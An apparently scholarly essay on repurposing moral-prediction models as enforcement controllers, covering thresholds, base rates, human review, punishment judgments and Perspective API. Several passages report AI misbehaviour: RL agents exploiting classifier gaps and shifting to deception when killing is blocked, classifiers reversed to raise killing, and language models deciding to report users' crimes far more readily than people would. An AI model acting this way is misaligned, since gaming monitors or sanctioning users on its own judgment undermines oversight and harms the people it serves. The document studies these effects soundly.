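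The Jiminy Cricket formula also reappeared, almost unchanged, in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for acts such as killing, stealing and deception. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent trained with this "artificial conscience" against one trained only for points. The agent with the conscience committed about 35% fewer violations and scored 27.65 points, compared with 29.67 for the other agent.

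To restrain agents without retraining them, Mujtaba and colleagues built a separate classifier for each kind of violation and combined its output with the agent's own preferences when the agent chose an action. Violations fell, but so did the game score, to 15.6 points when the classifier and the agent had equal weight and to 11.9 when the classifier had full control, about the same as the 11.98 scored by an agent that chose at random. In some scenes, the agent has to commit a violation to continue the game. The agents in Jiminy Cricket got through less than 4% of the games, which may be why restraining them did not seem to hurt their performance.

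The same classifiers could also make agents behave worse. When the preference was reversed, the agent with the artificial conscience rose from about 102 to 163 on an index of killing on which the random agent scores 100. This was as high as the agent trained only for points. This matters for premise 4 because a tool for enforcing norms works equally well for whatever norms its controller chooses.

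Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to select the most morally positive of the sentences proposed by a story-writing model. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1–30.5% higher on qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest alternatives, and the language was no worse. After further training on small samples of labelled posts, Delphi outperformed the best comparison model at detecting hate speech by 4.05% on one benchmark and 5.81% on another. In *ProsocialDialog* (2022), a classifier based on Delphi was the most accurate of those tested at recognising unsafe dialogue.

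The developers present these as positive applications, despite their disclaimer about using Delphi as a guide to everyday decisions. The two positions are compatible, since choosing a sentence for a story isn't giving anyone advice, and the hate speech test only labelled posts. But the disclaimer covers a less dangerous use than deleting posts, because people can ignore bad advice. If advice requires a more reliable model than Delphi, a hate speech detector that deletes posts without review would seem to require one too.

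A controller can get its constraints from moral reasons instead of predicted opinion. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a design in which one module works out constraints from these reasons and a guard module tries to keep the agent's actions within them. This makes premise 1 unnecessary, but somebody still has to decide which reasons count.

### Choosing the threshold

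Suppose that an operator knows the probability *p* that an act is a violation. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a wrongful sanction and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a missed violation. If the operator sanctions the act, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>FP</sub>. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* · *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Sanctioning is the better choice when (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>FP</sub> is less than *p* · *C*<sub>FN</sub>, which rearranges to

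*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

If a wrongful sanction and a missed violation are equally bad, the operator should act when the probability of a violation is above 0.5. If a wrongful sanction is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9. For a credible death threat, a missed violation might be nine times as bad as a wrongful sanction, in which case the threshold falls to 0.1.

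The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold can be used to calculate how bad one kind of error is assumed to be relative to the other. In Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.39 because it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a test set. If the scores were probabilities, this threshold would imply that wrongly blocking a command is about 0.64 times as bad as letting a violation through. That ratio may be reasonable in a game, but an operator who used the same threshold on people would be adopting it too, perhaps without knowing it.

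The platform has to judge how harmful each kind of error is, because the prediction doesn't include that value judgment. Even if it knows that 70% of respondents would call a message unacceptable, it still has to decide how bad it is to silence someone who did nothing wrong. A wrongful deletion harms the message's author and a missed insult harms its target, while the platform may barely notice either. The harm also depends on the sanction, so a permanent ban needs a higher threshold than a loss of reach. The platform could survey people about these harms, but it would then have to justify relying on their answers, which brings back premise 3.

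*p* is the probability that the message breaks the rule, and using the share of people who disapprove in its place would be a common mistake. If the platform's rule forbids messages that most users find unacceptable, and the 70% prediction is accurate to within a few points, the message almost certainly breaks it, so *p* is close to 1. If the rule forbids harassment, 70% disapproval may be weak evidence of a violation, because people also disapprove of messages that harass nobody. Entering 0.7 as *p* treats disagreement between users as uncertainty about whether the message breaks the rule.

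The formula also assumes that sanctioning a real violation is justified. If deletion would be unjustified even for people who did break the norm, no value of *p* is high enough to justify it.

Finally, a model's score may not be a probability, especially on unfamiliar data. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and tested it on Reddit. Only 58% of the Reddit comments that scored above 0.93 were toxic. An operator who considered a wrongful sanction nine times as bad as a missed violation would have thought a threshold of 0.93 cautious, but 42% of the sanctions would have been wrongful. When the researchers ran a version that reported comments to the moderators of a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false positives.

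### When violations are rare

In a hypothetical case, a controller checks one million acts, of which 1% are violations. It catches 92.8% of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 92.8% of the other acts (its specificity). The 92.8% figure matches Delphi's best-known test result, but it is only an assumption here because that test measured neither sensitivity nor specificity.

There are 10,000 violations, and the controller flags 9,280 of them. It also flags 7.2% of the 990,000 innocent acts, which is 71,280. Only 9,280 of the 80,560 flags are correct, or about 11.5%. The result depends heavily on how common violations are:

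| Acts that are violations | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 464,000 | 36,000 | 92.8% |
| 10% | 92,800 | 64,800 | 58.9% |
| 1% | 9,280 | 71,280 | 11.5% |
| 0.1% | 928 | 71,928 | 1.3% |

Sanctioning every flagged act in the 1% case would make sense only if missing a violation were at least 7.7 times as bad as sanctioning someone wrongly. For 90% of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the controller could flag only about 1,030 innocent acts, which would require a specificity of 99.9%.

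Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers show the same effect in practice. The one for killing was 92.5% accurate and caught 94.2% of killings, but its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.203. This implies that about 11% of its flags were right. For stealing, the share was about 6%. Killings were rare in the test games, with around 100 examples against nearly 20,000 scenes without one. The researchers deliberately favoured catching violations, reasoning that false positives do little harm in a game and only make the agent more cautious. That choice is reasonable for a game, but it would be hard to defend if the flags led to sanctions on people.

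The detector built by Neuman and Cohen is closer to that case because it is meant to recognise norm violations by people. They searched for simple rules that would separate violations from norm-following, and the best ones mostly added up signs of emotions such as shame and guilt. One test used descriptions of acts from SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101 that annotators had marked as legal or illegal. Only a small share were illegal, so the researchers matched 5,934 illegal acts with the same number of legal ones. The combined rules caught 87% of the illegal acts, and 80% of the acts they flagged were illegal. Balancing the sample is a sensible way to compare rules, but the results are a poor guide to how the detector would perform on everyday behaviour. These figures imply that it flags about 22% of legal acts. If 1% of acts were illegal and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the acts it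 flagged would be illegal.

A model whose scores matched real frequencies would already account for how rare violations are. It would seldom give an ordinary message a 0.9, and the threshold formula would work as intended. But developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of violations and innocent acts, as Mujtaba and colleagues did, because the model otherwise has too few violations to learn from. Suppose a score of 0.9 from such a classifier is correct for a population in which half of all acts are violations, so the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. If only 1% of acts are violations, those odds have to be multiplied by 1/99, which gives a probability of about 8%. An operator can make this correction only if it knows how common violations are, and it can't learn that by counting the controller's flags.

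### Adapting to the score

All of these calculations assume that people and agents behave as they did when the developers tested the model. Once the score has consequences, people and agents have a reason to lower it. Sometimes they do this by behaving better, as the operator wants, such as when a user rewrites an insult as a polite objection. But the controller becomes less effective when they lower the score without changing their behaviour.

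An agent that learns from rewards can exploit a classifier's errors without any intention to cheat. Suppose it considers many acts, some of them both harmful and profitable, and the classifier blocks most of those. The agent then chooses the most profitable remaining act, which may well be a harmful one that the classifier missed. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful acts in a random sample can therefore miss a much larger share of the harmful acts the agent chooses. Blocking one kind of harm can also lead to another. In the MACHIAVELLI games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games.

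People can deliberately make violations harder to detect. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes how speakers change their spelling, wording or symbols just enough to avoid automated moderation while their audience still understands them. If such changes cut the sensitivity in the example from 92.8% to 50%, the controller would make 5,000 correct flags and the same 71,280 wrongful ones, so only 6.6% of its flags would be right. People who post innocently have no reason to learn these tricks, and they would make up an even larger share of those it sanctions. Some might stop posting anything that could look like a violation, an effect the error rates would not measure.

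Rewarding moral behaviour may make a model worse at predicting moral judgments. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that training a model with 27 billion parameters on moral rewards reduced its accuracy on ETHICS from 78.0% to 66.5%. The model still gave clear yes-or-no answers, but more of them disagreed with the benchmark. The experiment tested an agent rather than a controller, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent trained to behave well can also judge the behaviour of others, or that a score from before such training still applies afterwards.

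Adaptation also complicates the argument for repurposing that an operator can publish whose judgments the model predicts, what question they were asked, and the threshold for enforcement. Users learn little from these details about which mistakes the model makes. They would learn much more if they could test messages against the model, but this would help evaders as well as honest users. Enforcement also changes the data used to train later models, as it has in predictive policing.

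### Abstention and human review

A controller can sanction an act when the probability of a violation, *p*, is high, do nothing when it is low, and pass the remaining cases to a person. If a review carries a loss of *C*<sub>R</sub> and the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>FN</sub> and 1 − *C*<sub>R</sub>/*C*<sub>FP</sub>. Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed violation, 9 for a wrongful sanction and 0.2 for a review. The operator should then ignore acts below 0.2, review those between 0.2 and about 0.98, and sanction automatically only above that. Adding review therefore raises the threshold for automatic sanctions from 0.9, which was best when the only options were sanctioning and ignoring, to about 0.98.

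Human review is most useful when the model's prediction is uncertain because the facts are unclear, since a reviewer can look at the context. When the facts are clear but people disagree about how to judge them, the reviewer's own opinion would decide the case. Strimling and colleagues' results suggest that this opinion would be a less accurate estimate of the average view than the model's score. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether to apply a written rule, estimate what most people think or use personal judgment.

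Time also limits human review. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each of the 80,560 flags in the example, they would need about 670 hours for every million acts. Nearly nine out of ten flags would be wrong, so reviewers would have to keep overruling the system, which they may not do reliably. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more when the data were unlike its training data, even though the model was less accurate on such data.

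Lai and colleagues propose conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance where to trust the model instead of reviewing each case. In their experiment, 240 crowd workers acting as moderators searched for comments containing particular words, and most of them could see the model's verdicts. They then chose a set of words, and the system reported a comment only if it contained one of them and the model judged it toxic. On Wikipedia comments, this was more precise than either the model alone or a simple rule that reports every comment containing a chosen word. On Reddit comments, it was more precise than the model but not the simple rule. The method therefore helped less on the Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar data, where the operator most needs to know when to distrust the model. Users could also learn to avoid the chosen words.

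A controller that abstains must still either hold the act back or let it go ahead until someone has reviewed it. Holding back a message or a payment delays the person, and a message about tonight's protest may be useless by tomorrow. Letting the act go ahead leaves the target of a real threat unprotected until the review. The operator has to choose the default, and that choice again depends on how bad it considers each mistake.

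## Judging an act wrong and judging that it should be punished

Premise 2 is that people who judge an act wrong also think it should be sanctioned. The platform's model predicts that 70% of respondents would call the message unacceptable, but not how many would want it deleted. If the two groups are mostly the same people, the operator loses little by treating disapproval as a request for deletion. If they aren't, the operator may be enforcing a norm that most of its users don't want enforced, even with a perfect score and a well-chosen threshold.

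### Four questions about one act

Whether an act has a certain feature, whether it is wrong, whether it breaks a particular rule, and whether a particular person should impose a sanction for it are separate questions that often have different answers.

Suppose Anna tells a friend that she missed his party because she was ill, when she just hadn't felt like going. Many people would call this lie wrong, though some would excuse it. It breaks no law, and probably no written rule of any kind. Her friend might reasonably reproach her, but it would be odd for a stranger to do so, and a fine would be absurd.

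People agree more widely that adultery is wrong, but whether it is illegal depends on where the couple live. In New York it was a crime from 1907 until November 2024. A betrayed husband can leave his wife, and their friends may take sides, but few people would expect the police to get involved.

A school dress code can ban short skirts even if nobody, including the teacher who enforces it, believes that wearing one is wrong. Since "short" is a matter of degree, people may disagree about whether a particular skirt is short, and someone who calls it short may still hesitate to say that the pupil has broken the code. If she has, the teacher may send her home, but a passer-by should not comment on her skirt.

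Moral prediction models usually predict whether people will judge an act wrong, but an operator that deletes messages needs to know whether the act should be punished.

### Wrong but legal

Many Americans reject premise 2 as a general principle. In November 2022, YouGov asked whether an act's being immoral justifies making it illegal, and 54% of respondents said it does not, while 26% said it does. Adults aged 45 and over were more likely to say it does not (64%) than younger adults (42%). Respondents also said, by 52% to 29%, that doing something illegal isn't necessarily immoral. But an abstract question leaves people to think of their own examples, and someone thinking of swearing will answer differently from someone thinking of assault.

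Polls on adultery suggest that many people judge an act wrong without wanting the law to punish it. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, 90% of American adults surveyed in spring 2025 said that it is morally wrong for a married person to have an affair. This was the only one of the survey's 15 behaviours that a large majority called wrong, though the survey left out acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as murder. In a YouGov poll of 2,595 British adults in March 2011, only 12% said that adultery should be illegal. The surveys are from different countries and 14 years apart, so one figure should not be subtracted from the other, but only a very large difference in moral opinion could explain the whole gap.

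When New York repealed its adultery law, Governor Kathy Hochul said that couples should handle such matters themselves, without the criminal justice system (Fortune, 2024). Several other states still have such laws, and most people there consider affairs wrong, yet charges have been rare and convictions rarer.

Pollsters have asked the same people whether abortion is wrong and whether it should be legal. In Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022), respondents who considered abortion wrong in at least some cases, about 70% of all adults, also said whether it should ever be legal despite being wrong. 48% of all adults said it should, and 22% said abortion should be illegal whenever it is wrong. More than two-thirds of the people asked therefore rejected the link that premise 2 assumes. Republicans and white evangelical Protestants, the groups most likely to call abortion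 wrong, also gave the first answer more often than the second.

The 48% may exaggerate the gap, because a single exception is enough for a "yes", even from someone who would ban nearly all abortions. Gallup's combined polls from 2013 to 2017 have a similar problem. Almost half of Americans called abortion morally wrong and only 20% wanted it totally illegal, but the middle option, "legal under certain circumstances", covers people who would allow very few abortions as well as people who would allow most.

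There is also evidence for premise 2, that people who disapprove of an act usually want it banned. The Pew Research Center report describes a strong alignment between moral and legal views, and notes that 86% of those who want abortion banned without exception also call it wrong in all cases. However, that figure doesn't measure how many of the people who call abortion wrong want it banned, which is what premise 2 is about.

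Pornography fits the premise better. In 2025, 52% of Americans said that viewing it is morally wrong, and *Americans' Views on Pornography*, by the American research organisation PRRI, reports that 52% said it should be illegal in most or all cases. Equal totals from separate surveys don't prove that the same people gave both answers. The overlap could be as small as 4% of the population, though it is surely much larger. The questions also differ, because someone might want to ban the industry to protect performers without condemning viewers. A 2013 PRRI survey asked the same people about both morality and restrictions. In that survey, 65% called viewing pornography wrong, while 56% wanted to make it harder to get online, a much milder measure than a ban.

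The link between disapproval and support for a sanction therefore seems to vary from act to act, and a platform has to know how strong it is for the messages it deletes. Let *w* be the share of users who call a message unacceptable, *s* the share of those people who want it deleted, and *t* the share of everyone else who want it deleted. Total support for deletion is then

*w* · *s* + (1 − *w*) · *t*

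The platform's model estimates only the share of users who judge a message wrong. If that share is 70% and none of the other users want the message deleted, a majority supports deletion only if more than about 71% of those who judge it wrong want it deleted. If 60% of them do, support is 42%, and the platform is deleting a message that most of its users would leave up. Many users who don't judge a message wrong may also want it deleted. For example, users of a support group for cancer patients may see nothing wrong with an advertisement for garden furniture and still want it removed.

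A defender of repurposing can fairly object that nearly all of this polling is about criminal law. Making something a crime can mean arrest, prison and a record, while deleting a message costs its author very little. Many people who would never have an adulterer arrested might happily see an insult removed. The surveys refute premise 2 as a general claim about disapproval and sanctions, but they leave open whether it holds for deletion. An operator would have to ask about the sanction it actually uses. (Whether majority support would then justify the sanction is the business of premise 3.)

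### Who should respond, and how strongly

People who agree that a wrong deserves a response may still disagree about how severe the response should be, and a wrongness score is a poor guide to that severity. Wheat and Goodwin (2025), in *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, asked 238 participants to judge wrongs ranging from theft to murder and to recommend punishments. How evil an act seemed helped to predict the recommended punishment even after the researchers accounted for how wrong it seemed, how much blame the offender deserved and the offender's character. The same people can therefore recommend different punishments for two acts with the same wrongness score.

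People also distinguish between condemning an act and permanently condemning the person who did it. In another of its November 2022 polls, YouGov found that 65% of Americans consider cheating in a relationship always immoral, but only about a quarter would call someone who cheated and was later faithful a bad person. An operator that permanently bans users for acts most people condemn may be relying on a judgment about those users that most people don't share.

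Who imposes the sanction matters too. *Beyond Right and Wrong*, the study in which people expected gossip but disapproved of it, measured this across 450 everyday norm violations. The scenarios came from SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101 and had a negative rule of thumb attached. In one, a man wore his friend's underwear. Each of 871 participants rated three scenarios, saying what family members and close friends, looser contacts such as coworkers, and strangers would do and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, informing an authority and keeping away.

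Participants expected the offender's close friends and family to do nothing 22% of the time, looser contacts 38% of the time and strangers 60% of the time. They expected verbal or physical confrontation 35% of the time from people close to the offender and 8% of the time from strangers. Yet anger, disgust and contempt made up 65% of the emotions they attributed to strangers, compared with 47% of those they attributed to people close to the offender. Participants therefore expected the least intervention from the observers they thought disapproved most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disapproval reliably led to sanctions. The researchers attribute this to standing, since a stranger usually lacks a friend's right to tell the offender off.

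A simpler explanation is that strangers may want the offender punished without taking on the trouble or danger themselves. If so, a platform that deletes messages would be doing what its users want, which would support the case for automated enforcement.

Some field evidence suggests that people sometimes think a sanction is deserved but don't deliver it. In the experiment reported in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, passengers saw someone commit either a small or a large violation. Those who saw a large violation felt worse and believed it deserved a stronger reprimand, but both groups reprimanded the offender directly at nearly the same rate, between 14% and 15%. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, studied 1,507 violations that 257 people encountered in their daily lives.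 People were more likely to confront an offender when they had more power or had suffered the violation themselves, and more likely to gossip when they had less power or the violation was severe. This is roughly what we would expect if confrontation is risky.

The risk explanation is less convincing for the answers about what observers *should* do. Participants in *Beyond Right and Wrong* took no risk by saying in a survey that a stranger should step in, but they still preferred restraint. They may have wanted to spare the imaginary stranger a dangerous argument, so the explanation can't be ruled out. The answers also aren't direct evidence of what people want from a platform, which is neither a friend nor a passer-by and has power over everyone who uses it. But an operator that cites public disapproval as its reason for acting can't assume that the public wants just anyone to act on that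 disapproval.

### Models that expect too much punishment

An operator might try to avoid premise 2 by having its model predict how many people would want a message removed, rather than how many would call it unacceptable. But language models seem to be biased on this kind of question.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* gave the same scenarios to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open-weight models. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The open-weight models overpredicted gossip by looser contacts by as much as 66%. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, a more direct sanction, while people preferred restraint under both wordings. The three proprietary models and one open-weight model shifted towards doing nothing when the observer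 was a stranger, so they had learned part of the human pattern.

The study also found that, in people's answers, the chance of a sanction rose gradually with the strength of observers' emotions. In several models' answers, a sanction was almost certain even when the emotions were only moderately strong, and perceived wrongness was related to sanctions in a similar way. These models' answers fit premise 2 more closely than people's did.

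Models with similar overall scores can also make opposite mistakes. When predicting whether people expected strangers to react, Llama 4 Scout identified 96% of the cases in which they did, but only 69% of its positive predictions were right. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 73% of these cases, and 80% of its positive predictions were right. A controller built on Llama 4 Scout would intervene too often, while one built on Claude Opus 4.5 would more often fail to act when people expected a response.

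The researchers suggest that the bias may arise because online text contains more outrage than everyday restraint, or because later training rewards models for condemning things clearly, but they did not test either explanation. They also deliberately did not tell the models whose views to predict. A prompt that named the population, like the one Strimling and colleagues used, might reduce the bias. However, the human answers may also be biased, since people often overestimate how harshly others will react. If these participants did so, the models' predictions were even further from how observers would actually react.

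A related problem affects models' own decisions about reporting crimes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that these decisions followed the models' judgments of what is right, not their predictions of what people do. On average, the models decided to report in more than 90% of cases but predicted that people would do so in only about half. The crimes ranged from adding $20 to a travel expense to an assault that put the victim in hospital, but the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship affected the models' own decisions much less than their predictions about people.

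The question about rightness was about reporting the crime, not committing it, so it directly concerned a sanction, and the models nearly always endorsed one. They used more words connected with loyalty, such as "betraying", when explaining their predictions about people than when explaining what is right or what they themselves would do. Those latter explanations put more weight on harm. The researchers also compared differently trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and found that training after the initial stage may contribute to the gap, though the pattern was not the same in every version.

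It isn't obvious that this is a fault. If people often fail to report a friend who has beaten someone up, an assistant that copied them would be worse for it. But an operator could not then defend the assistant's reports as what the community would have done. The study also can't show that people in general reject the models' standard. Its human check involved four annotators and 80 scenarios, and the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. All four agreed in only 61% of cases, so even the question about what is right was more divisive among them than the models' answers suggest. (Whether a deployed agent may report its own user at all is a matter of authority.)

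### From a feature to a violation

Some operators avoid predicting moral opinion. They write a rule that names certain features, such as obscene language, train a model to detect them, and treat every detection as a violation. But in experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, people who identified the features gave different answers from people who applied the rule. The approach can seem safer than predicting opinion because whether a message contains an obscenity looks like a question of fact.

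The researchers wrote four fictional codes, each banning three features:

- The dress code banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts.
- The school meal policy banned high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- The pet code for an apartment building banned dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
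- The forum guidelines banned threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the factual condition, people ticked features without seeing the code, and any tick counted as a violation. In the rule condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons by ticking features.

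The codes imply that both methods should give the same result, but the factual condition produced more violations in all four settings. The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothes and comments, and 15–20 points higher for meals and dogs. The two conditions' labels differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with the other two settings in between. Among meals on which people in the factual condition disagreed with each other, the labels differed significantly on 63%.

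Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If someone wrongly ticks each of three absent features 5% of the time, counting any ticked feature as a violation produces a false violation 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people in the rule condition were also less likely to tick the feature itself.

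Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Knowing that a code is for an office might change how people judge skin exposure, so a third group learned the setting, such as an office or school, before identifying features. Their answers still differed from those in the rule condition, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

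The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the verdicts of people who had read the code. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and produced more false positives in every setting. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20–40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to rule-violation labels improved a small model by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model gave an improvement of only 2.1%.

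The factual labels in this experiment are not moral opinions, and nobody said whether it is wrong to wear a short skirt or keep a large dog. The results therefore concern the step from "it has the feature" to "it breaks the rule" and don't test premise 2 directly. They still give reason for caution about reusing answers to one question as answers to another, even when the two seem logically equivalent. That caution applies to "Is this wrong?" and "Should the platform delete this?", which are not logically equivalent.

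### Why people were more lenient

People in the rule condition tended to treat close calls as non-violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that they gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict may harm someone in a way that misdescribing a feature does not. By the threshold formula, someone who thinks a wrongful verdict is twice as bad as a missed violation needs to be 67% sure that a dog is large before finding that it breaks the code, even if they would call it large at just over 50%. The experiment didn't measure how people weighed these errors, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

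Another possible explanation is that people are less willing to find a violation of a rule they dislike, though this doesn't fit the pattern very well. In two studies with 697 participants in total, Flanagan and de Almeida (2024, *Lawful, but Not Really*) found that many participants said conduct banned by an immoral statute is not truly illegal. Someone who thinks a dress code is unfair might similarly be reluctant to say that a skirt breaks it. But people would presumably object more to a ban on short skirts than to a rule about vegetables, and the gap was much larger for meals than for clothes.

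The leniency could also be a mistake. A landlord who bans large dogs may want the ban applied to every large dog, even if tenants would let a borderline labrador through. The researchers consider it an open question whether one should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. They note that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. An operator has to choose one of these standards, and the choice determines which of its model's flags are false positives.

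A related argument for factual labels is that they keep human prejudice out of the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice can't explain the gap in their data, because verdicts on meals and dogs have little to do with protected groups. Factual labels can also reflect prejudice, as when a system that predicts reoffending learns from arrest records.

The size of the effect on a real platform is uncertain. The labellers were online crowd workers in the United States and Canada, the codes were invented, and the answers affected no real tenants or pupils. The researchers also chose items where at least one of the features could arguably be present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in everyday use. The setting most like content moderation had the fewest significant differences, and a platform should not expect to find them on 38% of its messages.

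### Asking the question the operator needs answered

As a remedy, Balagopalan and colleagues propose showing people the rule and asking them whether an item breaks it. This costs more than reusing existing labels. At a minimum, they want developers to disclose the exact question labellers answered, and operators to test a model on rule-violation labels from the setting where they will use it. An operator that already has a model trained on factual labels could train it further on some rule-violation labels.

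This advice differs from that of Röttger and colleagues, who distinguish "descriptive" from "prescriptive" annotation by whose belief the labels record. Balagopalan and colleagues instead classify labels by what annotators think they are deciding. By that classification, all the annotators in the hate speech experiment gave factual labels, with or without guidelines, because none of them decided whether a post violated a content policy. Annotators who agree on what counts as hate speech might therefore still be stricter than they would be if they knew they were applying a policy.

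Giving annotators a detailed policy and asking for a verdict under it combines the two pieces of advice. Röttger and colleagues add that writing the policy down lets the people it affects see and challenge the belief it encodes. They also warn that guidelines always have gaps, where annotators fall back on their own judgment.

Even then, the platform would not know whether its users want the message deleted. A labeller can agree that a message breaks the rule and still think that a warning would be enough. To find out, the platform would have to ask specifically whether it should delete the message, show it to fewer people, warn the author, or do nothing. The answers would measure support for each sanction directly, so the operator would no longer need premise 2.

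Collecting enough judgments would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. A platform could afford this for a sample of messages, and would need a model to predict the answers for the rest. It would then have to check that model for the bias towards punishment described in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, using messages for which its own users had been willing to take no action.

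## Automated content moderation as enforcement of predicted opinion

Since 2017, websites have moderated comments in a similar way to the hypothetical platform that deletes messages at 70% predicted disapproval. That year Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores a comment's "toxicity" by how readers are likely to perceive it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Perspective attracts more criticism than its closed competitors, which may be no better, because its makers published their definitions, some of their data and some of their own failures.

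### How Perspective made a score

Crowd workers first read comments one at a time, without seeing the conversation around them. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or otherwise "somewhat likely" to make a user leave the discussion or give up on sharing their perspective.

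Jigsaw then combined the ratings into a label. In a later version of the documentation, copied by the moderation software project ModsysML, the label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic is labelled 0.6. A model learned to predict these labels from the text. For a new comment, it returns a number between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw described as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. This is an acceptability score like the one in the platform example. It doesn't measure severity, so a comment that everyone finds a little rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

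The raters reported their own reaction to a comment's tone and, in some cases, guessed whether it would drive other people away. They were not asked whether it should be removed. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave, whereas the raters' instructions required only one of the two. The link between rudeness and leaving is also disputed. In a 2025 experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts keep some readers engaged. The labels therefore give an operator little support for premise 2, that people who disapprove of a comment want it sanctioned.

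Perspective's scores are also weaker support for premise 1 than they seem. In the documentation's example, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. But Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real comment sections, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a score doesn't correspond to any level of agreement between people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared scores with people's answers and found that only about half of the participants agreed a comment was toxic when Perspective put the probability at 90%. Some of the gap may be due to differences between these participants and Jigsaw's raters, but an operator who took 0.9 to mean that nine in ten of its own users would find a comment toxic could still have been badly wrong.

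### What websites did with the score

Perspective only returned scores, and each website decided what to do with them. For example, Talk, a commenting platform used by dozens of news publishers, has a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's guide to the feature, *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scores higher, the commenter sees a warning and can edit the comment. If the edited comment scores below 0.8, it appears as normal. If it still scores above 0.8, the system holds it until a moderator, who sees the score, accepts or rejects it.

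On an early page, Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, recommended against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. It suggested using scores to help moderators choose what to review, readers choose what to read, and authors reconsider what they had written. Later documentation listed fully automated moderation and judging a commenter's character as uses to avoid.

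Even so, Talk blocks the comment before anyone at the website has seen it, which makes it an enforcement controller. The sanction lasts until a moderator reaches the comment. Perspective's documentation suggested that a website with few moderators might publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest. Whether such a system is "human moderation" in practice depends on how many moderators the website has.

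Warnings are a milder intervention, and there is some evidence that they work. Rieder and Skop mention that Jigsaw drew encouragement from the game *League of Legends*, where 92% of players reportedly changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks. The figure comes from a magazine article, not a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show how many players would have improved anyway. Jigsaw also built Tune, a browser extension with a dial that let readers hide comments above a chosen score. Hiding comments this way needed much less justification than deleting them, because the comments stayed up for everyone else and readers don't need authority over an author to stop reading.

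Two technical details undermine the defender's claim that a model treats the same post the same way every time. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention, so an insult at the end of a long comment didn't affect the score. Jigsaw also retrained the model without reliably telling users. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. A website that kept its threshold at 0.8 could have become much more lenient without its staff choosing to change anything.

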